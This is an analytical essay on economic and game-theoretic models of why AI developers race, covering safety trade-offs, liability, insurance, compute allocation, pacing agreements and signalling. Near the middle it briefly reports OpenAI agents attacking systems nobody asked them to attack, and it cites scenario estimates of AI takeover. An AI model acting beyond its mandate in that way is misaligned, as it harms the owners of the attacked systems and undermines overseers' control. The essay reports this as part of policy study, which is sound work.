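These percentages are useful for showing which way the risk moves and how strongly, not as forecasts. They are so high partly because the model assumes that taking no precautions makes disaster certain, which is true of very few technologies.

The number of developers is the easiest of the three quantities to observe. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to merge, although competition law may be an obstacle. As an exception, they found that extra developers can make the race safer if each developer knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak developers take risks, and a weak developer is less likely to win against many rivals.

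A company can have an enmity close to 1 without any ill will toward its competitor if losing the race would put it out of business. Between states, enmity depends more on what each fears the other would do with the technology. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and setting up joint projects.

Another way to reduce enmity is to share the prize. Bova and colleagues study the windfall clause, a proposal under which developers promise in advance to donate a large part of any extremely large profits. Suppose that enmity is 1, every developer pledges half of its winnings, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. Winning is then worth 0.8 (0.5 kept, plus 60% of the 0.5 donated), and losing is worth 0.3 instead of nothing, because the loser values the winner's donations at the same rate. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so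 a leader with a lead of 0.2 can raise its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. In many versions of this model, all the developers gain by signing. Making the winner pay is difficult, since a developer rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings.

The importance of skill is the hardest of the three to change because it depends mostly on the technology. If progress depends on rare expertise, a mediocre developer that skips its tests will still be behind. But if several developers could build the same thing and testing takes up half the schedule, skipping the tests may decide the race. Armstrong and colleagues think the best available option is to steer research towards approaches in which developers gain little by taking risks.

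### One choice and one winner

Developers in this model choose their level of safety once, in a single race. Real developers usually release one product after another and can respond to what their rivals did last time. Askell and colleagues point out that cooperation is easier in repeated contests, because a developer that cuts corners can expect others to retaliate in later rounds. They warn that single-round models are likely to make people too pessimistic, but they also think a race could resemble a single round if AI advanced so quickly that one breakthrough put a developer years ahead.

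*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Developers earn something in each round, and whoever finishes first wins a much larger prize. Careless developers move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their own gains. Some developers are always careful, some never are, and some start carefully and then copy their opponent's previous move. Developers imitate strategies that earn more, so those strategies spread.

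When the prize was far off, the earnings from each round mattered more, and the careful and copying strategies did best. When the prize was close, the careless strategy prevailed unless disaster was very likely. Repeated rounds therefore encourage safety, but least when developers believe they are close to winning the prize.

Han and colleagues also calculated how likely a disaster has to be before developers behave carefully in a short race. Suppose a careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one. If carelessness brings more than a 33% chance of disaster, two developers are both better off when both are careful. But careful behaviour spreads by imitation only if that chance is above 78%. The thresholds differ because a careless developer facing a careful one takes the whole prize instead of sharing it. Between 33% and 78%, developers end up careless even though they would all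 prefer that everyone be careful. With five developers, the upper threshold rises to 94%.

Han and colleagues conclude that when the risk of disaster is below 33%, carelessness is best for the group and regulation would do harm by slowing useful innovation. This is a fair warning against assuming that more caution is always better, but their measure of welfare counts only what the developers gain. If a disaster would also hurt people outside the race, caution becomes worthwhile at a lower risk.

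Assuming a single winner is also too simple for most markets, where the second and third companies often do well. An enmity below 1 captures some of this, since it gives the losers part of the benefit. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) uses a smoother contest, in which a developer's chance of winning equals its share of all developers' total performance. A developer with 60% of the total has a 60% chance of winning, so a small cut in safety raises its chances slightly and cannot turn certain defeat into certain victory.

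In the main version of their model, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins the race. Armstrong and colleagues instead count only the winner's risk, because a developer whose AI causes a disaster first has in effect won. That makes sense for a single decisive invention, but less so for products that several companies sell at the same time. If five developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster and their risks are independent, the chance that all five avoid it is only 59%. Adding developers can therefore increase the danger even if competition doesn't make any of them less careful.

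Later models relax other assumptions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows a catastrophe to be far worse than losing the race, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) lets two companies change their speed during it.

### When safety makes the product better

The score c − s rests on the strong assumption that any gain in safety reduces speed by an equal amount. This is true of some precautions. For example, a company that waits a month for test results launches a month later. But a car that stays on the road is both safer and easier to sell, and engineers who find a dangerous fault early may avoid a long repair.

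Suppose the original model is adjusted so that safety lowers a developer's score by only a fraction k of what it did before, making the score c − ks. Each cut in safety now gains less speed, so the follower has to cut more deeply to overtake. The leader's safety becomes Δ/(ke). With a lead (Δ) of 0.2 and an enmity (e) of 1, halving k from 1 to 0.5 raises the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. If k falls to 0.2, the leader can take every precaution. If safety has no effect on the score or improves it, nobody gains by cutting it, however small the lead or great the enmity.

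Economists who study AI use the term "safety tax" for the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. Jensen and colleagues observe that this tax can be small or even negative when only safe systems sell, citing self-driving cars as an example. But a company that makes self-driving cars may still face a high tax when it decides what its cars should do. A car that drives itself only on motorways is easier to make safe than one that also handles city streets, but customers will want the car that does both.

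The size of the tax also determines whether a close race is dangerous. Jensen and colleagues found that when the tax is low, a government can subsidise the weaker developer without much harm, because both developers remain careful even when they are level. When the tax is high, the same subsidy brings the two closer together and encourages both to be less careful. A large subsidy to one developer can work better, since that developer may then get so far ahead that it can be careful without losing the race.

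Competition encourages AI companies to fix failures that customers notice, but gives them much less reason to work on preventing rare catastrophes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the example of chatbots that present invented claims as fact. These errors put off banks and other customers who need reliable answers, so a company that eliminated them would gain a large commercial advantage. But a customer choosing between two chatbots cannot tell which is less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened.

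Developers also have less commercial reason to fund research into rare catastrophes because they have to pay for it in advance, and rivals can often copy the results if it succeeds. With more competitors, each developer has fewer sales over which to spread the cost. Trout notes that economists have found this effect even where customers want safer products.

Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. Fewer respondents chose "much more" priority when the examples of safety research included common problems like biased decisions. Trout takes this as a sign that companies neglect catastrophic risks in particular. This is weak evidence because the survey measured researchers' preferences, not company spending, but it is consistent with the distinction between harms customers do and don't notice.

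Making safety cheaper may not make the product safer, either. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, and a developer with better safeguards may release a more powerful system. *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a hypothetical breakthrough in safety after which companies deploy systems that are just as risky as before. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states racing over time and finds that safety improvements can even increase the total risk, because states may then deploy technologies they would otherwise have left alone. Past a certain point, further improvements do reduce the risk. The adjusted formula above omits this effect because it assumes that developers choose only how careful to be, not how powerful a system to build.

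### Who pays for the disaster

In the original model, a disaster leaves every developer with nothing. Bova and colleagues note that this could happen without any deaths, for example if governments banned the technology because of an accident. But many disasters would hurt some people much more than others.

If the harm falls entirely on outsiders and the developer keeps its profits, neither the leader nor the follower has any financial reason to take precautions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a milder version of this hazard externality, in which companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are spread out, delayed or hard to trace to their source.

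If a disaster ruins only the developer that caused it, and the loser keeps whatever second place is worth, the follower can count on 1 − e by staying behind, even if the leader fails. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, this assumption raises the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.7, because the follower has something to lose by gambling. With an enmity of 1, second place is worth nothing, so the follower has no reason to avoid the gamble and the leader's safety doesn't change. Similarly, Han and colleagues found that the thresholds in their short races were the same whether a disaster hit only the careless developer or its careful rival as well.

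The law has to make a developer that has nothing to lose pay damages, on top of losing the prize, to restrain it. Let L be the damages as a multiple of the prize, and keep enmity at 1. If the follower overtakes with safety x, it has a probability x of winning the prize, worth 1, and a probability 1 − x of paying L. This gamble is worth taking only if x is greater than L/(1 + L), so the follower will not cut its safety below that level. The leader can then choose a safety of Δ + L/(1 + L), up to a maximum of 1.

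With a lead of 0.2, damages equal to a quarter of the prize raise the leader's safety from 0.2 to 0.4. Damages equal to the whole prize raise it to 0.7, and damages of four times the prize raise it to 1. Liability has this effect even if customers know nothing about safety and the developers are bitter rivals.

But a company cannot pay more than it has. Lawyers call an organisation "judgment-proof" if it lacks the assets to compensate its victims. If a developer would go bankrupt after paying damages equal to a quarter of the prize, the threat of damages sixteen times as large will not make it more careful. Smaller developers may therefore have less to fear from a lawsuit than larger ones, although they can cause just as much harm.

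Trout considered whether AI companies could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on their finances in mid-2025, Google's parent company and Meta could have paid. Several AI start-ups would probably have gone bankrupt, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors. Trout had expected companies' inability to pay to be the main problem but concluded that it wasn't, partly because it is hard to imagine Sam Altman or Elon Musk behaving very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents. A start-up that is losing money may worry much more about falling behind this year than about a lawsuit over an unlikely disaster.

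Trout proposes requiring developers to insure themselves against catastrophes. Insurers would charge careless developers more, so developers would face a regular expense instead of only a remote threat. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though the company did not fund the research. The proposal also depends on insurers being able to tell which developers are careless. It cannot cover human extinction, because no insurer could pay for it and no court would be left to award damages, so a developer's only reason to avoid extinction would be not wanting it to happen.

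## Why developers who fear disaster still race

In 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents attacked systems that nobody had asked them to attack. That September, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, a group that behaved just as badly might be able to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*), but all three men's companies kept competing.

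One explanation, from Cowen's *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), is that Amodei, Altman and Musk each sincerely believe the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI, so each thinks he would serve the world best by winning. This is the same argument for competing, with the other American developers as the careless rivals.

But a developer could behave the same way without thinking itself better than anyone else. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that 1,171 employees of frontier AI developers signed in July, describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Several economists have tried to explain why that pressure persists even when everyone in the race could lose everything.

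### When staying out saves a developer little

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety delays AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm that leaves the race gives up its chance of winning and still suffers if someone else causes a catastrophe. Firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins", Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026).

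Suppose a rival will build a dangerous technology whatever anyone else does, with a 40% chance of catastrophe. A second developer values a catastrophe at −100 and winning safely at +40. If it stays out, its expected value is −40. If it enters, it has an even chance of winning, but the overall chance of catastrophe rises to 45%. Its expected value is then −45 from catastrophe plus 11 from winning safely (half of 55% of 40), or −34. Entering is therefore the better choice, although the developer would much prefer that nobody built the technology.

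The result depends on how much the developer's own entry adds to the risk of catastrophe. In this example, entering stops being worthwhile if it adds more than 10 percentage points. If it added none, even an enormous loss from catastrophe would not keep the developer out, because the developer would face the same risk either way. Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to the United States and China. Standard investment theory predicts that great uncertainty makes investors wait, yet both countries are accelerating while acknowledging that AI could fail catastrophically. In Tan's model, a worse potential catastrophe does not deter them.

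This reasoning is stronger for a minor competitor than for a leader, whose own work may be a large part of the danger. Followers also learn from leaders. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese developers, because they would have less capable models to imitate and worse algorithms to steal. A leading developer that says the technology is coming anyway may be underestimating how much its rivals' progress depends on its own.

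In a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, when the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm spends a larger share of its resources on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. Above a critical number of firms, this danger turns the expected value of achieving AGI from positive to negative for each firm, but firms keep racing.

In this model, giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the same critical number. If there are few firms, they may use the extra resources to make AGI safer, so restricting their access to chips could do harm. Extra resources make a catastrophe more likely once there are too many firms. Dziuda therefore favours both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain.

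The model also explains why a company might ask for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds everyone lets a company be more careful without falling behind. But critics warn that regulation could mostly protect established firms from new competitors. A company that wanted this protection would ask for much the same rules, so asking for regulation doesn't prove that a company wants to be more careful.

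### Compute, safety knowledge and danger

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain why firms might race towards an outcome they fear. Gan tries to estimate how much faster they go as a result, and how much each cause contributes.

Gan's model covers the period between the arrival of an AI that can automate the engineering of new AI models and the arrival of one that surpasses human experts in every field. Three developers each have a stock of compute, meaning chips and the data centres and electricity to run them. Each chooses how to divide its compute between serving customers, making its models more capable and making them safer. At full speed, the split is 45% for customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

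At that speed the whole period lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because better models help with the research, so the first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months and the second half only about three. Slowing down is hard because each developer's compute doubles every six months regardless of what the developer decides. If all three halve the share of compute they devote to capability research, the period lasts 22 months instead of 18.

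Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later model less dangerous. A year of research at the normal rate cuts the danger at each later level of capability to 36% of what it would otherwise have been. A slower developer has had time to build up more of this knowledge when it reaches the most dangerous models.

Gan defines the hazard as the monthly rate at which a catastrophe occurs if none has happened yet. Part of the hazard comes from having a powerful model in use, and part comes from training a more powerful one whose properties nobody knows. A developer that pauses its capability research removes only the part that comes from training.

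Delay therefore gives researchers more time to learn, but it also leaves the world exposed for longer to models that are already dangerous. If researchers learned nothing from safety research, delay would only prolong the exposure, and in the calibrated model even developers acting together would not slow down. With Gan's numbers, the learning reduces risk more than the longer exposure adds to it. At full speed, one more month of delay would reduce the total hazard over the whole period by 0.083, or 8.3% in Gan's units.

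### Why the hazard externality and the contest multiply

A developer in the model accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes at least 2.75% of hazard. Of this, 0.25% makes up for receiving its reward a month later, and 2.5% makes up for being less likely to win the commercial prize.

But because of the hazard externality, the developer counts only the danger to itself, which is a third of the danger to all three. Delay therefore seems worthwhile to the developer only if it removes three times as much hazard (3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%).

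A common rule changes both parts of this calculation. If all three developers slow down together, none loses ground to the others, so a month of delay means a loss of only 0.25%. In agreeing on the rule, they also consider the danger to all three. They would therefore accept a month of delay for a reduction in hazard one thirty-third as large as a racing developer would demand.

Gan compares racing with a common rule by removing each cause of the extra speed separately:

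| Situation | Hazard reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| Hazard externality removed, contest kept | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| Contest removed, hazard externality kept | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Developers who race finish in 18 months, while those under a common rule take 69 months. Their risk of disaster is also 69 percentage points higher. Removing only the contest for the prize lowers that risk from 75% to 12%, which by this calculation accounts for 91% of the difference.

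The answer changes if the hazard externality is removed first. That lowers the risk from 75% to 33%. Removing the contest afterwards lowers it to 6%, so the contest explains only 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the two causes multiply each other. A developer that ignores two thirds of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including its better chance of winning the prize. Asking how much of the risk is due to the contest is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. Gan also reports the contest's average share across the two orders, which is 65%.

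The contest matters less in a version of the model where racing at full speed has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe. In this version, it explains 69% of the difference in risk if Gan removes it first and 20% if second, for an average of 44%. The common rule also reduces the risk by less, from 25% to about 4%.

The common rule in this model maximizes what the developers themselves expect to gain, so it may not be the best policy for society. It leaves out both the people a catastrophe would harm and the patients who might be waiting for an AI-discovered cure. A 69-month schedule would also be hard to sustain. With compute doubling every six months, each developer would finish with almost 3,000 times as much as it started with, while using only 0.06% of it for capability research. If the rule could delay the finish by at most a year, the chance of catastrophe would be 47%.

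Adding developers makes the race more dangerous in Gan's model, where the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two developers, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. The model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues gives the same result, even though its extra firms divide up a fixed pool of resources, while each new developer in Gan's brings its own compute.

### What one developer can achieve alone

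One developer can slow down without waiting for a common rule. In Gan's model, if one of the three developers cuts its capability research from 50% of its compute to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. A common rule limiting all three to 0.06% would lower it to 6%, so the developer acting alone achieves about 27% of the reduction that the three could achieve together.

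Even this improvement comes mostly from the developer's own restraint. If its rivals had carried on as before, the risk would still have fallen to about 61%. Their response accounts for the remaining four percentage points of the reduction.

Cutting the chance of a catastrophe by 18 percentage points would be extremely valuable to the world, but the developer would give up nearly all its chance of winning to achieve it. According to Gan's formula, finishing about four years behind two rivals reduces that chance from one in three to about one in a hundred. The developer therefore has a strong incentive to break any unilateral promise to slow down.

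When all three are nearly level, rivals slow down in response if the prize is large enough compared with the rest of their business, and speed up if it is smaller. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues offer a more hopeful model, in which a firm that convincingly commits to moving more carefully can lead its competitors to slow down too, leaving all of them better off. Both models test only whether slowing down gives profit-seeking rivals a reason to do the same. They leave out the influence Amodei expects a careful developer to have through recruitment, shared safety methods and law.

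More safety research also reduces risk less when developers' speed isn't limited. If all three developers in Gan's model raised their safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, and the chance of catastrophe would be 54%. If they also followed a common rule on speed, it would be 4%. Gan therefore expects that the White House Accord, which leaves speed to each company, will not slow the race.

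### Why sharing every discovery would slow the race

In Gan's model, complete openness would slow developers as much as a common rule would. If every developer immediately published its discoveries about capability, none could get ahead. Faster research would bring everyone's finishing date forward equally, so it would not improve anyone's chance of winning the prize.

Openness also removes the hazard externality. A developer that keeps its research secret gets all the benefit of finishing sooner but bears only a third of the danger. If it publishes its research, its rivals share the benefit in the same proportion as the danger, so it no longer gains by passing danger on to them.

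AI Futures Project suggests using the same incentive by requiring AI companies to spend part of their compute on safety research and publish the results. A company could secretly use this compute to make its models more capable, but it would then be funding, alone, a discovery that all its competitors could use.

Gan's result requires immediate and complete publication, which no leading developer practises. Even a short delay gives the publisher a head start, and developers would have a reason to withhold their best ideas. The model also leaves out foreign competitors, whom publication would help, and criminals, who might use the published discoveries. It shows that secrecy helps make racing profitable, but not that publishing everything would make the world safer.

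### Where Gan's numbers come from

Gan took several of the most important numbers from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress. The group wrote that it was highly uncertain about both the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of making AI safe, but that it would give some figures "for the sake of example". These included three leading companies, a full-speed period of a year and a half, and a 75% chance of an AI takeover, which would fall to about 40% under strict regulation. Gan used the last figure to work out how quickly safety research reduces danger. The calculations show what would follow if these figures were right, but provide no evidence that the figures are right.

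Gan also assumed that racing developers spend half their compute on capability research, and calculated how strong the contest must be to make them do so. At that speed, each month of delay removes 8.3% of the hazard. Impatience and the hazard externality can explain why a developer would refuse a month of delay that removes up to 0.75%, so Gan attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest. That figure is what the other causes leave unexplained, since nobody measured how much finishing early improves a company's chance of winning.

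This explains why the contest matters less when the assumed danger is lower. If racing has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe, delay removes only 1.7% of hazard a month, leaving about 1% for the contest to explain. Below about 12%, impatience and the hazard externality alone would push developers past the assumed speed, so the contest is not needed to explain it. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers gave median estimates of 5% to 10% for an AI catastrophe. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed race, where the danger should be higher, but they are low enough to make the contest's importance uncertain.

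Gan also assumes that the prize is half of everything the developers have at stake. In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. If the prize were a quarter of what is at stake and the rest of the model stayed the same, developers would spend 8% of their compute on capability research instead of 50%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

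The 69 months and the 91% come from one invented scenario, but some of Gan's conclusions don't depend on them. As long as delay makes the technology safer, and does so more when developers are moving faster, the hazard externality and the contest both push developers to go faster than they would if they chose their pace together. The two causes also multiply each other, whatever their sizes.

Gan's developers also choose a research share once and keep to it, so they cannot cooperate by responding to what their rivals do.

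### When danger can end the race

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than a firm racing at full speed. Once the leading firm's technology goes beyond what safety research can handle, a catastrophe becomes possible and would end both firms' profits. The firms can avoid the danger completely by advancing only as fast as safety research does, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

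They look for equilibria, outcomes in which neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone. The result depends on the danger of racing, λ, expressed as a single constant rate. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow as its own technology advances, β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's advances, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of full speed. Then:

- pacing can be an equilibrium if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β);
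- racing at every stage can be an equilibrium if λ is no more than (1 − g)α.

The term 1 − g is the extra speed that firms gain by racing instead of pacing. If both race, their profits grow at α − β, because each firm's progress partly cancels the other's. If the danger is too small to outweigh this shared gain, both would rather race, and no agreement to pace will last. To rule out racing, the danger has to outweigh α, the larger gain from a firm's own progress. A leader then does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does.

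With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research advancing at half of full speed, the limits on danger are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5 the firms race, and above 1 permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. In between, either outcome is possible. At a danger of 0.9, two evenly matched firms would each be 16% better off pacing together than racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, the leader ends up about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. Each firm's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do.

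Firms can sustain pacing in this middle range if each threatens to race permanently once the other stops pacing. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. Faster safety research and more patient firms make pacing easier to sustain, although even very fast safety research does not always rule out racing.

This seems to contradict Tan's conclusion that a worse catastrophe does not deter racing. The results differ because of how much danger a developer can remove by slowing down. With two firms, the danger depends entirely on the leader, which can make both of them safe by slowing down until its rival catches up. If a catastrophe would happen anyway, slowing down does not make a developer any safer.

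High risk may also fail to stop a race once the leading firm's technology is far beyond what safety research can handle. Even if the firm paused, its existing technology would stay dangerous for a long time, until safety research caught up, so the firm may prefer to keep racing and take its chances. An agreement to pace development is therefore easier to reach before the technology becomes very dangerous, when fewer people are likely to feel the need for one.

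### Why hidden progress makes slowing harder

A firm can threaten to punish a rival's cheating only if it can detect the cheating. AI developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals may not know how advanced those models are. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their model as a fixed delay between developing a technology and releasing it, during which the other firm cannot see the technology.

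If firms detect racing only after a delay, one can race in secret while its rival is still pacing. If the delay is six months and safety research advances at half of full speed, the cheater gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed progress before anyone notices. Its rival can then start racing but can't erase the lead. In the middle range of danger, provided the danger doesn't grow too much as the technology advances, there is a maximum delay beyond which firms benefit from cheating and can no longer sustain pacing. If the danger is high enough, pacing can survive any delay, and if it is low enough, pacing will fail even with a very short one.

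A firm can therefore gain by letting outsiders see its progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside a developer, such as those from METR, could shorten the period in which it can cheat undetected. Unlike Gan's complete openness, this arrangement would reveal how advanced the developer's models are without revealing how it built them. Amodei's proposal also relies on such evaluators to verify a promise to slow down. But a developer's own transparency can reassure only its rivals, and it also needs to know what they are doing before it can safely slow down.

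Evaluators might not be enough to stop a race even if every developer let them in. Both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know exactly how dangerous racing is, but real developers disagree about the danger. A developer that thinks the danger is low may see that its rival has slowed down and treat this as a chance to get ahead.

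## How developers react to rivals' moves and announcements

Developers usually can't see how far their rivals have got, so they infer it from launches, investments, test results and promises. The economist Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling explains why some of these are better evidence than others. A signal is convincing if it would be too hard to fake. For example, a difficult degree can impress employers even if the course taught nothing useful, because less able students would have struggled to finish it. Listeners have much less reason to believe a statement that anyone could easily make, unless the speaker has nothing to gain by lying.

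### Launches, funding rounds, test scores and safety pledges

A launch is the best evidence of capability because rivals can try the product the same day. They also learn whether people want it, which can't be established in a laboratory. But a launch may understate the developer's lead, since it may have better models that it hasn't released.

A multibillion-dollar funding round is some evidence that a developer is doing well, because investors are risking their own money, sometimes after seeing results that rivals haven't. It is better evidence that the developer will do well in the future, because the money will pay for chips and researchers even if the investors have overrated the current model.

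A developer can manipulate its model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, by training the model on similar questions or by publishing only the tests on which it did best. Rivals learn more once outsiders can use the model and repeat the test.

A safety pledge is easy to make if nobody checks it. Rivals have more reason to believe a developer's pledge if it delays a finished product or gives outside evaluators access, because a developer that secretly planned to race would not want to do either. Safety announcements can also reveal capability. For example, a rival interested only in speed could take Anthropic's stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a sign that the company was making good progress.

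A developer can prove its speed by releasing a better model, but it has no equally simple way to prove that it is holding back, because a long silence might mean restraint, failure or secret work. Rivals therefore tend to get stronger evidence of each other's speed than caution.

### Announcements with more than one audience

Most announcements are meant for investors, customers or recruits, but rivals read them too. In April 2023 TechCrunch reported on a document that Anthropic had prepared for investors. The company planned a model ten times as capable as the best AI of the day, and predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This gave investors a reason to put money in quickly, and competitors a reason to think they had two or three years to avoid permanent defeat. In the terms of Armstrong and colleagues' model, such a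 prediction raises enmity by making losing look worse, and can do so even if it is wrong.

Recruitment creates a similar problem. Researchers like to work on the most advanced models, so a developer has a reason to hint at breakthroughs it hasn't released. Its rivals know this and will discount the hint, but they may not ignore it completely, because they could lose the race if it is true. A rival that fears losing more than it fears a bad launch will rush its product even when it thinks the hint is probably exaggerated.

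### Is it safer to know how far rivals have got?

If rumours make developers hurry, accurate information might be expected to calm them down. Armstrong and colleagues found that it can do the opposite. In their model, developers who know each other's capabilities cut safety most when they are nearly level, while those who know only their own cut it most when they are weak. With two developers, the model's formulas give these average risks of disaster:

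| What the developers know | Skill matters a lot, bitter rivals (μ = 2, e = 1) | Skill matters less, milder rivals (μ = 1, e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities, not even their own | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 42% |

Secrecy is safer than openness in the first column and more dangerous in the second. When each developer knows only its own capability, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which means its rival must be weaker still. When capabilities are public, the danger arises when the two developers are nearly level. Doubling the range of possible capabilities roughly halves the chance that they are nearly level, but it cuts the chance that both fall below a given standard to a quarter. Secrecy therefore becomes relatively safer as capability matters more. Complete ignorance is safest because neither developer can tell whether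 it needs to cut corners, but real developers know at least something about their own capabilities.

These results assume that the developer with the higher score always wins, however small the difference. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a developer whose score is higher by d wins with probability

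1/(1 + exp(−md))

where m is the "decisiveness" of the race. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a developer with a lead of 0.1 has a 65% chance of winning, and if m is 50, its chance is 99%.

Public information is more dangerous than private information only in fairly decisive races. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, where μ is 1.44 and enmity is 0.9, the switch happens when decisiveness, m, is 6. In a race that depends more on luck, cutting safety adds less to the chance of winning, so developers who can see that they are far apart have little reason to cut it. Developers who can't see their rivals don't know the race is lopsided, so they are slower to stop cutting safety.

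It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is, but Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one, as each generation of AI models largely is. If so, publicising small differences between the leading developers could be dangerous, while revealing a wide gap should be safer. But Stafford and colleagues found that a wider gap lowers the risk only when enmity is low, and raises it when enmity is high. North Korea, for instance, developed nuclear weapons despite being far behind.

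Letting rivals see how advanced a developer's models are is most useful when they have already agreed to slow down. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information can be dangerous, but developers in their model choose their level of safety only once and have no agreement to enforce. Their finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict Fudenberg and Koh's case for outside evaluators.

### Sputnik and the missile gap

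Emery-Xu and colleagues apply their model to the Cold War. Before October 1957, the United States underestimated the Soviet satellite programme and gave its own a low priority. The Soviet launch of Sputnik, which anyone with a radio could confirm, showed that the Soviets were slightly ahead. President Eisenhower made the American programme a priority again, and the United States launched a satellite in January 1958, after a failed attempt in December. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. This is weaker evidence that secrecy prevents races, since neither superpower was competing with South Africa for anything it could have won with a few bombs.

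The Soviets, by contrast, boasted about their long-range missiles but hid the evidence. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". He hoped the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete and would give way to Soviet demands. According to papers in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the Soviets did everything they could to keep the true number from American intelligence.

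The Soviets' boast about their missiles backfired when the United States began building its own as fast as it could. The US Air Force had privately estimated that the Soviets might have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains that the supposed gap came from comparing the number of missiles America planned to have with an estimate of how many the Soviets would have in the future. This comparison made it easy for the United States to appear behind. A developer can make the same mistake by comparing its own schedule, including delays, with the best that a rival might achieve.

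In September 1961, after identifying Soviet missile sites for the first time, American analysts wrote in *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) that they were on firmer ground than ever before. They cut their estimate of operational Soviet missiles from between 140 and 200 to between 10 and 25, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. Even that was too high, as the Soviets had four and the Americans about 40. As with the atomic bomb, discovering that the rival was far behind did not stop the American programme, and the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

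Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Americans might not have taken such a risky course if the Soviets had backed up their claims. But the claims were false, so the Soviets couldn't have done that. Even if the claims had been true, the United States probably wouldn't have given up, since a country that fears attack has a reason to build missiles even from a distant second place. The episode does show that an easily made claim can have serious consequences when the listener is frightened and can't check it.

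### An experiment on reacting to a rival

Historical cases make it hard to separate a developer's reaction to a rival from everything else that happened at the time. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report a controlled test. They recruited people online and paired them at random, and each person played a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each then saw what the other had chosen. Each race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was about nine rounds.

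The player who got furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Unsafe moves also paid more in each round. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If only one chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. But the winner, and only the winner, could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

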